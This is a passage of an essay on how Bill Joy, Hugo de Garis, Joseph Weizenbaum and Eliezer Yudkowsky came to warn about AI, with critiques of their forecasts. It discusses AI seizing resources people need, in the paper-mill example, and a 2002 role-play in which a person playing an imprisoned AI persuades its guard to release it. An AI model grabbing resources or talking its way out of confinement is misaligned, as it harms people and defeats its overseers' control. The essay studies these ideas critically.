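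Joy could hardly dispute that software is fragile, having complained about it for two decades. But he drew the opposite conclusion from Lanier's, that unreliable engineers should not be designing a successor species. Both conclusions can hold if software can do harm but not predictably. Lanier's argument also does not address the biological danger, since germs do not run on human code. Lanier himself wrote in *One Half a Manifesto* that if immortality became cheap, "the horrific biological weapons of Bill's scenario" would roughly follow.

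Lanier's argument was strong against programs that people write line by line, as nearly everyone did in 2000, but it fails for programs that learn their behaviour from examples. Samuel's checkers program had already found its own weights in the 1950s, and large neural networks do this on a scale no programmer could match by hand. They still make strange mistakes, but one wrong weight among billions seldom breaks them. In 2016 such a program beat one of the world's best players at Go, the game Holland had used to show how little speed could achieve.

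### Dyson and the liberty of inquiry

Freeman Dyson replied to Joy's essay, which had quoted him in support of its argument. Joy quoted Dyson on the "glitter of nuclear weapons" and on Hiroshima, about which Dyson said nobody had had "the courage or the foresight to say no". *Weapons and Hope*, in Issues in Science and Technology, mentions that the two men debated each other and that Dyson described the debate in an article. The article appeared in The New York Review of Books in February 2003 as a review of Michael Crichton's *Prey*, a novel about a swarm of tiny robots that escapes from a company. The Kurzweil Library's *The Future Needs Us!* (2003) called the article a libertarian response.

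Dyson first dismissed the swarm on physical grounds, because air is so thick for a tiny robot that it could fly only about as fast as a snail moves. He agreed with Joy about the danger from germs, but thought Joy had overlooked how well biologists behaved in the 1970s, when they paused experiments that combined the genes of different organisms, met to agree on safety rules, and then resumed. He took his objection in principle from John Milton, who argued in 1644 against licensing books before publication. Milton's opponents feared that books would spread moral ruin like a disease, and Milton replied that censors would suppress virtue along with sin and would not be wise enough for the job.

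Joy could readily accept the first example, since the biologists' pause was a small, voluntary case of relinquishment. But it worked among a few hundred people who mostly knew each other and had little money at stake, and he was worried about global industries. Milton's argument is harder for him to answer, because someone would have to decide which knowledge to forbid, and Joy did not say who. Still, unlike a bad book, which a reader can reject, an engineered disease also infects people who never chose any contact with it.

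### After the essay

Dixon reported in October 2000 that Joy was giving talks or publishing follow-ups at least once a week, and that people compared the essay to Einstein's 1939 letter warning Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Joy was still publishing the warning in autumn 2001, in the magazine Resurgence.

That same autumn, somebody mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory, though he died before any trial and some experts doubt the evidence. If the FBI was right, one person did use a biological weapon, as Joy had feared, but he had years of training and access to a government laboratory.

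Joy left Sun in 2003 and joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins in 2005, where he invested largely in clean energy. That October he and Kurzweil wrote "Recipe for Destruction" for *The New York Times*. Scientists had just reconstructed the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and had put its full genetic sequence in a public database. Joy and Kurzweil called this extremely foolish. They wanted an international agreement not to publish such sequences, and a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses. Joy now supported defence, which he had dismissed in 2000, and Kurzweil wanted a piece of knowledge kept secret. They agreed on the narrow ban that Kurzweil had proposed and on the danger for which Joy's case was strongest, and their argument did not involve AI.

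### The forecasts against 2026

Joy and Moravec both gave dates for their forecasts, which most people who warn about machines avoid doing. Joy's main date is still four years away, but the others have passed.

| Forecast | Due | By October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joy: molecular electronics matures and makes a lot of money | About 2010 | Has not happened; chips still use silicon transistors |
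| Joy: the breakthrough to machines that assemble things molecule by molecule | About 2020 | Has not happened |
| Joy: machines a million times as powerful as a personal computer of 2000, in quantity | 2030 | Home computers well short; data centres past it |
| Joy: an intelligent robot is possible | 2030 | Software far ahead of robot bodies |
| Moravec: a vacuum cleaner that maps the house | Before 2010 | On sale at about that time |
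| Moravec: general-purpose household robots | Perhaps 2010 | Not yet in ordinary use |

Joy's forecast of a millionfold increase in computing power by 2030 is the easiest to check. A fast desktop processor of 2000 could do at most about 4 billion simple calculations a second. Nvidia's best graphics card for home computers, released in January 2025, can do about 105 trillion, some 26,000 times as many. Power therefore doubled about every twenty months, and at the same pace a home machine in 2030 would be about 200,000 times as powerful as one in 2000, a fifth of what Joy expected. But Joy wrote only of machines built in quantity, which need not be home machines. Nvidia already sells data centres a rack of 72 linked chips that is more than a million times as powerful as the 2000 processor, so Joy did well by the standard of thirty-year forecasts.

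Joy's forecast was good, but for the wrong reason. Molecular electronics, the news that had changed his mind in 1999, contributed nothing. Engineers kept Moore's law going, more slowly, by reshaping silicon transistors and printing them smaller, and they got the rest of the increase in computing power by building chips that do thousands of calculations at once. Joy's earlier belief that progress would stop in 2010 was also wrong, so he had replaced one mistaken premise with another and ended up closer to the truth. A listener who checked Hasslacher's claim in 1999 and found it premature would have gone back to feeling safe.

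Joy's forecast was least accurate about which kind of machine would become intelligent. He imagined intelligence arriving in robots, which would then have to learn to build more robots. Programs now converse, write software and solve hard mathematical problems, while robots still struggle with laundry and none can build another from raw materials. Joy had considered copying inside computers but set it aside because "at worst it disables a machine or takes down a network". That was a fair description of a virus in 2000, but an intelligent program can also copy itself, without a factory, onto any suitable computer it has access to.

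## Hugo de Garis: a builder of brain-like hardware predicts a war

Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher, was deliberately trying to build the successor to humanity that Joy feared he had been helping to build unintentionally. In the 1990s de Garis led a project in Japan to make an artificial brain, and while working on it he told journalists that people would one day go to war over such machines.

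### Evolving circuits in a chip

De Garis started with a simulated network of 16 neurons that made a pair of stick legs walk. He used a genetic algorithm, the method that Holland had invented. De Garis (2001), in *The Artilect War*, an early version of the book he published in 2005, described the steps:

1. Each neuron connects to itself and to all the others, which makes 256 connections. The strength of each takes eight binary digits to write down, so a string of 2,048 digits describes the whole network.
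2. The computer makes 100 random strings, builds a network from each, and measures how far its legs walk.
3. It deletes the strings whose legs did badly and copies the others, flipping an occasional digit and swapping sections between pairs.
4. It tests the copies and repeats the cycle for hundreds of generations.

Nobody has to know the right strengths in advance, just as Samuel had not known the right weights for checkers.

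A dozen such networks noticeably slowed de Garis's computer. In the summer of 1992 an engineer told him about field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose wiring is set by a string of digits. De Garis realized that he could evolve that string and test each circuit on the chip itself. In 1993 he moved to ATR, a research institute near Kyoto, and announced that he would build a brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001. Most researchers were then working with tens or hundreds of neurons, and people laughed at him.

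He grew the networks inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each update their state at every clock tick according to their own state and their neighbours'. With enough rules, trails of cells will lengthen, turn and branch like nerve fibres. De Garis wrote about 11,000 rules by hand for a flat grid and then some 60,000 for a three-dimensional one. In 1996 a student, Felix Gers, devised a much simpler version that would fit on the chips, and Michael Korkin, an engineer in Colorado, built the CAM-Brain Machine (short for "cellular automata machine") to run it. The machine grew networks of about 1,000 neurons in a box of 24 × 24 × 24 cells, tested tens of thousands in a few seconds, and kept the best one as a module. People would then connect up to 64,000 modules by hand to make a brain.

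In theory, the machine was fast enough to steer a robot. A full set of modules contains about 885 million cells, and the machine could update 130 billion cells a second, or the whole brain almost 150 times a second.

### What he delivered

In December 1997 de Garis still promised the billion neurons on time and wrote that he already had 10 million, according to his website as quoted in *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*. When he visited the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory in California, shortly before the machine was ready, the plan was for 40 million neurons in up to 32,000 modules, according to Berkeley Lab's *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*. By September 1999, according to a statement that a reader copied to Slashdot, the project expected at most 75 million, about a thirteenth of the original aim.

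The brain's first job would be to control Robokoneko, a life-sized robot kitten, by radio. Bioprocess Online (1999) reported that the team would evolve the brain on a computer simulation of the kitten before building the robot. De Garis did not get that far in Japan. The manufacturer had stopped selling the chips, so Korkin had to test the remaining stock himself, and the first machine arrived in 1999 with faults. Proper experiments began only in mid-2000. By then ATR had let de Garis go, and he had moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (February 2001), he wrote that his team was "starting to design and build" the first artificial brain. Starlab went bankrupt that year.

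The 75 million figure was the capacity of the machine's memory. In early 2001 de Garis was still evolving modules one at a time, such as one that could tell whether a line was moving up or down. Some evolved badly and some not at all, and he had no theory to explain why. He admitted in the book that he still had no artificial brain to show people.

There is little independent evidence of what the machine accomplished, because the reports by Berkeley Lab and Bioprocess Online both describe plans. The hardware certainly existed, since a Belgian speech-processing laboratory bought one of the four machines, but nobody seems to have built a brain with it.

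### From atoms to asteroids

De Garis's forecast did not depend on his machine. It was about artilects, his short form of "artificial intellects", by which he meant machines vastly more intelligent than people. He relied on Moore's law, as Joy did, but took it much further. If the trend continued to about 2020, a single atom would store one bit (a 0 or a 1), and an object the size of an apple would store about 10²⁴ bits. Ordinary computers give off heat whenever they erase a bit, so a solid block of such circuits would explode. Reversible computing, in which the machine never erases anything and can run every step backwards, would in principle remove the heat and with it any limit on size. De Garis put the number of atoms in a large asteroid at 10⁴⁰ and allowed a trillion bits to simulate each of the brain's ten billion or so neurons. One asteroid could then hold

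10⁴⁰ ÷ (10¹⁰ × 10¹²) = 10¹⁸ human brains.

In a 2008 conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*, de Garis compared speeds instead. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, and each connection carries at most about ten bits a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits a second. He estimated that a hand-held device whose atoms switched in a quadrillionth of a second would process about 10⁴⁰ bits a second, or 10²⁴ times as many.

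This estimate depends on reversible computing. Erasing a bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, so a device that erased 10⁴⁰ bits a second would give off at least 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a million times the power that humanity uses. But de Garis would still be right that machines can far outdo the brain on this measure even if they were much slower than he estimated. At 10²⁰ bits a second, 10,000 times his figure for the brain, the minimum heat is about a third of a watt. Real chips are nowhere near that efficient, but the laws of physics do not rule it out.

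Some of de Garis's colleagues objected that speed alone does not make a machine intelligent. He agreed in 2008 that the best supercomputers were close to the brain's speed and yet "far from being intelligent by human standards". He expected neuroscience to supply the missing knowledge once researchers had molecule-sized robots to explore the brain. He argued that this knowledge must be obtainable because nature already assembles intelligent, conscious beings out of molecules. That is a good reason to think that artilects are possible, but not a basis for predicting when they will be built.

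The one firm date he gave has passed. IBM did store a bit on a single atom in 2017, in a laboratory experiment near absolute zero, but hard disks at the time used about 100,000 atoms per bit.

### A war between people

Artilects might exterminate humanity, in de Garis's view, as casually as people swat mosquitoes. But the war he predicted would be fought between humans, over whether to take that risk. He called those who want to build artilects Cosmists, because they take the view of the cosmos, and those who would stop them Terrans, after the Latin for earth. De Garis presented his sequence of events as speculation:

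1. Household robots improve every year, and their owners begin to ask how clever the robots will get.
2. Something goes wrong. A robot poisons its owners, for example, or military robots get out of control.
3. The public demands a limit on machine intelligence. Some countries hold out because their economies depend on the industry, but eventually almost all of them agree.
4. The Cosmists go underground. A few hundred of them settle on an asteroid, pretending to be miners, and develop artilects there along with weapons to defend themselves.
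5. The Terrans find out and threaten to destroy the colony. The Cosmists threaten the Earth in return, and one side attacks.

In the 2008 paper, the war starts on Earth with a Terran coup and a purge. The Terrans have to strike early because they would lose to a finished artilect, and the Cosmists, knowing this, arm themselves in advance. De Garis did not think people could avoid the conflict by becoming artilects themselves, as a third group, the Cyborgs, would want to do. He argued that a grain of suitably engineered matter in the head could outthink the rest of the brain by a factor of trillions, so the Terrans would treat a Cyborg as an artilect in disguise.

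Both sides would think mass killing was justified. The Terrans would kill millions of Cosmists to save billions of people, and the most fanatical Cosmists would value one artilect above trillions of human lives.

De Garis based his predicted death toll on a graph of major wars, which showed 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. He extended the curve to the late twenty-first century and got billions of deaths, which he called "gigadeath". If the toll rose from 1 million in 1815 to 75 million in 1945 and kept growing at the same rate, a war in 2090 would kill about 9 billion people, which is nearly everyone. But the curve has only three points, and de Garis left out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed at least 20 million people by 1864. With that war included, the toll did not rise between 1864 and 1918. No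 war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. Nuclear weapons could kill billions, but the graph does not show that such a war is likely.

He also thought the two sides would be evenly matched. When he asked lecture audiences whether humanity should build artilects, he had expected about one in ten to say yes, but usually about half did. They risked nothing by raising their hands, however, and he himself expected most people to side with the Terrans once they were frightened.

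De Garis's own comparison with the Cold War seriously weakens his forecast. He likened the quarrel over artilects to the dispute over who should own capital, which also divided the world between two heavily armed camps. The United States and the Soviet Union spent four decades threatening each other with destruction but never fought directly. He replied only that the stakes would be higher this time, but higher stakes also give both sides a reason to hold back.

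### When the worry began

De Garis's best-known warnings came while he was building the machine, so it looks as though the work had frightened him. In August 1997, Finney's *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* summarized a *Wired* interview in which de Garis described the two camps. By September 1999, de Garis was calling a war that killed billions "almost inevitable", in a passage quoted in *Artilects & stuff*.

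De Garis (1990) wrote *The 21st. Century Artilect*, a philosophy paper that he dated May 1989, three years before he heard of the chips. It already included the artilects, the Cosmists and the "Terras", and a conflict between them on a "planetary and military scale". The paper gives no death toll for this conflict and spends more time on the danger from the artilects themselves. De Garis argued that a machine that improves itself by random experiment may alter its own "moral circuits", and that people could not predict the result because they would not be clever enough to follow it. He suggested avoiding the conflict by sending the Cosmists to a distant planet, though he doubted that the Terrans would feel safe. In the book, this idea became the asteroid colony that starts the war.

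He had returned to university at about 40 to study AI, and began evolving networks in about 1989. If he ever built brains without concern, it was as a student, when he worked with 16 neurons, and he describes no such period in the autobiographical part of the book. He therefore fails the first test for a conversion, as Turing does.

The one change of mind he reported went the other way. For about ten years he presented both sides without choosing, until friends called him a hypocrite for expecting everyone else to choose. He then decided that he was a Cosmist. He wrote "Publicly I'm Terran" and "Privately I'm Cosmist." Wiener had stopped sharing his missile work and Joy had proposed relinquishment, but de Garis went on building. He argued that human-level machines were decades away, that robots would do a great deal of good before then, and that only the debate had to start early. That view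 is consistent with wanting a ban later. But de Garis also wrote that he was prepared to risk human extinction for the sake of artilects, so he was warning people about an outcome that he partly wanted.

### Flake or genius

De Garis knew he had a credibility problem. A literary agent told him the manuscript was well written but "fantastical". He tried to interest the philosopher Peter Singer in the ethics of artilects, and Singer replied that he could not decide whether de Garis was a "total flake" or a "genius ahead of his time". De Garis printed the reply in the book. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, later described the book as a religious apocalypse. This description fits the Cosmists, since de Garis wrote of religious awe at the idea of building gods, but it does not rebut the Terrans' fear of being wiped out, which does not depend on religion.

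The warning also brought him attention. In the 1980s he had campaigned in the European media for what he called men's liberation, and he wrote that this had taught him how to push an ideology. He helped found a film company to put the artilect war on screen. He believed that ATR had tolerated him partly because he made the laboratory famous. A forecast that brain-building will decide the fate of the species also makes the work seem important enough to fund. None of this proves he was insincere. He wrote of his horror at the thought of being remembered as the "father of gigadeath", and said he knew something of genocide because the Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz.

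After five years at Utah State University he moved to China in 2006, where he taught at Wuhan and then Xiamen. There he won a grant of 3 million yuan, about $436,000, for a four-year "China-Brain Project" starting in 2008. It was meant to connect 15,000 evolved modules, less than a quarter of the number he had planned in Japan. He retired in late 2010, before the four years were up. A biography from about that time, in Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*, still gives his forecast as a war in the second half of this century, probably fought with molecule-sized weapons and possibly killing billions.

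### What the hardware taught him

De Garis's work on the machine did teach him something about the danger, because he usually did not know how his modules worked. He did not try to find out, since the genetic algorithm uses only a circuit's score. He called this evolutionary engineering, and a "black art". In the book he counted it among the Terrans' best arguments, because people who cannot explain a module of 1,000 neurons will hardly be able to promise that an artilect is safe. Engineers now train large neural networks by a different method, making small calculated corrections to the connections instead of random changes, but they too do not know how the resulting systems work.

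De Garis had made a version of this argument in 1989, so the machine at most confirmed it. Not knowing how a circuit works also doesn't show that it will harm anyone, and his modules, which detected moving lines, did nothing worse than fail.

His experience as a builder gave him more reason to expect delay. He had planned a billion neurons and after eight years was still testing modules of a thousand. This seems to have partly shaped his views, because he doubted that the intelligence explosion Good had described would happen for at least fifty years or so. He thought scientists would have to work out the brain piece by piece, and he did not expect to live to see an artilect. That slow progress also gives his two camps time to form and arm themselves. But whether they would do so depends on voters, governments and armies, which he had not learned about from his work on evolving circuits.

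## Joseph Weizenbaum and Eliezer Yudkowsky: a program's users, and a line of reasoning

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, learned a good deal about how the public would react to intelligent machines from a program that had no understanding, whereas de Garis learned nothing about this from his circuits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, had no program to learn from and changed his mind by reasoning. Of the conversions before 2012, Weizenbaum's comes closest to resting on a demonstration alone, and Yudkowsky's to resting on an argument alone.

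### How ELIZA answered

Weizenbaum developed ELIZA between 1964 and 1966, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. A user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a large computer, and the reply came back on the same typewriter. The best-known version imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients by turning their words back to them.

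Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, worked through the sentence "You are very helpful":

1. The program looks up each word in a list of keywords and swaps "I" and "you" as it goes. "You" is a keyword, and the sentence becomes "I are very helpful".
2. Each keyword has its own templates, which the program tries in order. The first template for "you" fits only sentences containing "I remind you of", so it fails. The next fits any sentence containing "I are".
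3. This template cuts the sentence into four pieces: whatever comes before "I" (here nothing), "I", "are", and "very helpful".
4. A reply rule puts the stock words "What makes you think I am" in front of the fourth piece, and the program prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".

The next time the same template fits, the program uses the next reply rule on the list, so it seldom repeats itself. If a sentence contains several keywords, the program responds to the one with the highest rank. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" above "I" because people who say "everybody" usually have someone specific in mind, so the program responds to "I know everybody laughed at me" by asking who in particular the user is thinking of.

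When a sentence contains no keyword, the program replies with an empty remark such as "Please go on", or with something it stored earlier. In the sample conversation, the user mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come to the session, and much later types the single word "Bullies". The program has no rule for that word, so it uses the stored remark and asks whether this has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come. The question looks like insight, but the program would have asked it after any other word it had no rule for.

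The largest list Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords. He had the program play a therapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. The program's users make the same assumption about its replies, and so read into them an understanding that the program lacks.

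Unlike Samuel's checkers program, ELIZA did not learn. Weizenbaum had written all its rules, so he could learn little from it about what machines could do.

### What the users did

Weizenbaum published ELIZA's rules partly to make the program seem less impressive. He wrote that once people know how a program works, each of them thinks "I could have written that". He also reported that some users had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He noted that people increasingly based important decisions on what computers printed, and that ELIZA showed how easily a program can create an illusion of understanding, and so perhaps of sound judgement. He wrote that "a certain danger lurks there", then moved on to other topics.

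Weizenbaum was still hopeful in 1966, so his later opposition was a change of view. He wanted a better ELIZA that would learn from many people, build a picture of each user and detect the user's contradictions, and he thought it might become a useful conversation partner.

The University of St Andrews lecture slide *Joseph Weizenbaum* lists three reactions to his program ELIZA that shocked him. People wanted to talk to it in private, therapists suggested automating therapy, and people believed it had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. In his book he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. In 1966 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues, who had written a similar program, proposed that a hospital computer could treat several hundred patients an hour.

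The secretary's request is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, without expecting it to understand them. She may have known she was typing to a program. The users who could not be convinced did hold a false belief, but Weizenbaum did not say how many there were. Colby's proposal is the best evidence of the three because he was a professional who knew how such programs worked and was willing, in print, to put one in a therapist's place.

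Sixty years later, people still react this way to far more capable programs. An engineer at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote that she had felt "heard & warm" after talking to it. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* notes that some observers immediately thought of ELIZA.

### Decisions that machines should not make

Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced its 280 pages to a short argument:

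1. It is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because nobody can put some parts of human experience into a language.
3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy with them.

Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who worked on AI, pointed out that the first premise is harder to apply than it looks. Elections, for example, treat voters as anonymous units, and they should.

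Weizenbaum wrote that he saw no way to set a limit to the intelligence a computer could attain. The point of his second premise was that a computer learns about the world through different experiences from ours, so its intelligence must stay alien in some human matters. A machine that sentences criminals might know every statute and precedent, for example, but it would never have been afraid of prison. Good expected machines to seize power, whereas Weizenbaum feared that people would appoint them to such positions.

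He also had an argument about responsibility that does not depend on either premise. Programs often become so complex that nobody understands how they reach their results, and managers and physicians then act on these results without feeling responsible for them. Wiener had worried about much the same habit, which he called intellectual laziness. Buchanan accepted the problem but drew a milder conclusion. He thought that a competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and remains willing to overrule them, and that programmers can help by writing programs that show their reasoning. This remedy worked for the programs Buchanan knew, whose rules people had written, but it is much harder to apply to large neural networks, which are as opaque to their engineers as de Garis's modules were to him.

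Weizenbaum wanted scientists to renounce any project that puts a machine in the place of "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", and any project with irreversible effects that nobody can entirely foresee. Buchanan replied that almost any interesting research has unforeseeable effects. Weizenbaum said that he was not imposing his own criteria and only wanted people to refuse when their conscience told them to. This makes the proposal weaker, because Colby's conscience presumably allowed him to propose automated therapy.

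Weizenbaum also suggested that scientists who stop dangerous research should not have to explain why. Buchanan rightly objected that the public and its representatives cannot make informed decisions if scientists give no reasons.

### John McCarthy's review

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote the most hostile review of Weizenbaum's book. He circulated a draft in the spring of 1976 and published a version in *Physics Today* the following January. He derided the book as moralistic and hostile to the rational view of the world that computer models support. The physicist Daniel Greenberger complained to the magazine that the book had severely criticized McCarthy's work, and called the choice of reviewer "letting the wolf tend the sheep" (Greenberger 1977, *Book-review complaint*). His complaint about the editors was fair, but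 it does not affect the merits of the review.

McCarthy had written in the draft that the book owed much to the politics of the new left. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, dated 16 April, compared this to the old habit of calling people communists. McCarthy also saw no objection to machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that cutting connections in the front of the brain also "cures" certain disorders, but does terrible harm. He described surgeons who, after years of seeing patients as things to cut and sew, come to see everyone that way, including themselves. He feared that machine therapy would lead patients to think of themselves as objects, which he thought would be "prohibitively costly to human culture".

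McCarthy (1976) replied within days in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*. He agreed to drop the sentence about the new left unless he could find a clearer way to put it, and admitted that he had been wrong to call science the main source of knowledge. He conceded less on therapy, writing that if the operation destroys part of the personality, it is simply not a cure. He thought work on a computer therapist was premature, and wanted doctors to test any such program for benefits and side effects, as they do other treatments. He also asked how a poor graduate student could be sure of not committing what Weizenbaum called an obscenity. Weizenbaum had given examples, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer, but no definition that would answer the question.

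McCarthy also denied that different experience makes a mind alien. He argued that people who are both deaf and blind form views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. But they have human bodies and grow up among people who care for them, so the comparison shows only that a mind can form such views without sight or hearing.

Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, took a better position between theirs. Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, agreed that there would be an enormous cultural gulf between people and an intelligent computer. Psychiatrists and judges need to share a culture with the people they deal with, so a computer would be unsuitable for either job. But he called this a technical judgement rather than a moral one. His version can be tested, and it could prove false of later machines that absorb a great deal of human culture.

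There is now some evidence on McCarthy's test. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues reported a randomized trial of a therapy chatbot, Therabot, in the journal *NEJM AI*. Among 210 adults, those who used it for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list. Four weeks is short and a waiting list is a weak comparison, but the result is evidence against the view that such a program could not help. It does not answer Weizenbaum, who objected to what patients would come to think they are, and would have objected even if their symptoms improved. Nobody has measured that change in how patients see themselves, and it is not clear how anyone could.

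McCarthy and Weizenbaum were still arguing ten years later. In *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (1986) wrote that he had not heard of anyone trusting an expert system too much, and thought that any such mistake would be "rudely corrected", as other overconfidence is. At that time hospitals in North America were using the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose maker relied on software for safety where earlier models had used hardware. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died. The maker at first insisted that the machine could not have done this. The correction took about a year and a half, and it came that soon only because the injuries were severe, whereas the harm from a therapist's or judge's bad advice is much less visible.

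### How far ELIZA changed him

Weizenbaum published an article on computers and society in *Science* in 1972. In *Partisan Review*, Weizenbaum (1975) attacked the AI pioneer Herbert Simon for treating a simplified model of human behaviour as a complete account. Weizenbaum's change of view was therefore well under way before his 1976 book, though his explanation of it dates from that book, ten years after the events.

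Weizenbaum's concern also had other causes in those years. The Defense Department had partly paid for the work on ELIZA, but after the war in Vietnam he put "Defense" in quotation marks when he wrote its name, and he called it, on the whole, bad. He had also seen as a child what a state can do to people it does not regard as people. He was born in Germany in 1923, and according to Edge his family left in 1936 to escape the Nazis. In July 1976 he attacked research on recombinant DNA, which is unrelated to programs like ELIZA. His objection to treating life as an object was evidently broader than ELIZA, and he would probably have held it without the program.

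Weizenbaum learned from ELIZA that people will credit a machine with understanding on very slight evidence, but his belief that this is dangerous came from elsewhere. Colby saw the same readiness and thought such programs could help with the shortage of therapists. The demonstration was necessary to Weizenbaum's particular warning but could not have produced it alone.

### Yudkowsky's first argument

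Yudkowsky was still a teenager when he took up the idea of an intelligence explosion, mainly from Vinge. In 1996, in an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*, he argued that if computers double in speed after every two years of research, and computers do the research, the second doubling will take one year, the third six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that research needs only faster thinking. Chip designers also have to build factories and wait for experiments, and these don't speed up in proportion.

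Yudkowsky wanted this to happen as soon as possible. He wrote of disease, old age and torture, and feared that war or runaway nanotechnology would destroy the planet first. A greater intelligence would solve these problems, and he made reaching it the foundation of his ethics. He later gave this hope a more formal basis:

1. Either something is truly worth doing or nothing is.
2. If nothing is, it makes no difference what anyone does, so this possibility can be ignored when deciding.
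3. If something is, a much more intelligent mind is likelier than people are to discover it, and will then do it.
4. People should therefore build such a mind.

If *p* is the chance that something is worth doing and *V* is the value of having a superior mind do it, building the machine is worth

*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pV*,

which is positive however small *p* is. In July 2000, a few months after Joy proposed relinquishment, Yudkowsky and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to build the machine.

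### How it came apart

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of blog posts in September 2008. By his account, it began in 2000 with a small doubt about the zero in that sum. Some people might prefer that a machine not kill them even if life has no ultimate meaning. If so, the second case involves a loss, and someone who puts that loss at *L* will value the machine at *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*. If *p* is 0.1 and *L* equals *V*, that value is −0.8*V*.

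At first he was bothered that such people would have a reason to fight his project, but he did not conclude that his plan was dangerous. To satisfy them, he set out to design a machine that would respect human wishes, as a precaution against the case he considered unlikely. He published the result in 2001 as the book-length *Creating Friendly AI*. Working out in detail how a machine could have good aims then destroyed his belief that it would find them for itself. He wrote that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw what they would have done.

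The reasoning, in the form he later defended, goes like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find actions that bring about a given result.
2. Finding such actions does not determine which result to aim at. Natural selection, for example, produced wings and eyes without aiming at anything people would call good.
3. People respond to moral arguments because evolution gave them brains that do. A machine built differently need not respond to any of them.
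4. Its aims therefore depend on how people build it, and greater intelligence only makes it better at pursuing them.
5. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources, including those that people need to live.

Suppose a machine's goal is to make as much paper as possible. A weak planner considers only changes inside the mill and makes 100 tonnes a day. A stronger one also considers taking the town's entire water supply, and makes 140. The stronger planner does more harm with the same goal, and making it even smarter will not help, because giving the water back would not produce more paper. In a chapter published in 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that such an AI does not hate you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

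### His memory against his papers

Yudkowsky warned readers about his recollections, writing that he could not bear to read his old work, that people who had been there had already corrected him once, and that he was not sure of the order of events or even the years. He also had a reason to tell the story neatly, since the posts were lessons in how to give up a mistaken belief, and a clear moment of defeat makes a better lesson than a muddle.

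Documents from the time suggest a more gradual change. *Creating Friendly AI* begins by asking whether an artificial mind would help or harm people, so Yudkowsky was publicly treating harm as a serious possibility by mid-2001. In March 2002, more than half a year before he says he saw his own folly, he set out to show that confining a dangerous machine might not work. He played an imprisoned AI over a text link and persuaded a volunteer, who was playing its guard, to let him out. These records still fit his account of a retreat in stages, in which he repeatedly improved his plan without admitting that its premise was wrong. He probably admitted this in late 2002, after he had already begun to worry.

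Yudkowsky's case meets all three tests for a conversion, although the only evidence for why the last step happened is his own recollection. No machine was involved, since the programs of 2002 gave nobody a reason to expect a superhuman intelligence soon, and Yudkowsky himself played the imprisoned AI. His circumstances influenced him as well as his reasoning. He began to look for the flaw because he wanted to avoid a quarrel over his project, and he found it because he had an institute and could work on the question full time.

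Yudkowsky's history is also a warning about conversions by argument. In 1997 he was sure of his reasoning, and he concluded that the machine should be built as fast as possible. Since he was as convinced by that argument as by his second one, readers have to check the second for themselves. All its steps are written out, so they can check it in a way they cannot check Weizenbaum's recollections of his users.

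The first four steps are hard to fault as an argument that an intelligent machine need not be good, but they do not show that it probably won't be. That depends on how its makers choose its aims, and they do not choose at random. A program trained on an enormous amount of human writing absorbs human ideas about right and wrong, though nobody was training programs on that scale in 2002. Yudkowsky replies that a machine can know what people value without valuing it, as a good confidence trickster does.

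## Stuart Russell, 1995–2016: a textbook question becomes a research programme

Yudkowsky worked out his argument outside the universities, and few of the people building AI read it. Stuart Russell reached much the same conclusion about ten years later. Many of the people building AI had learned the subject from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. More than 1,300 universities in 118 countries use it, according to his biography at a Cambridge research centre.

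### An open question

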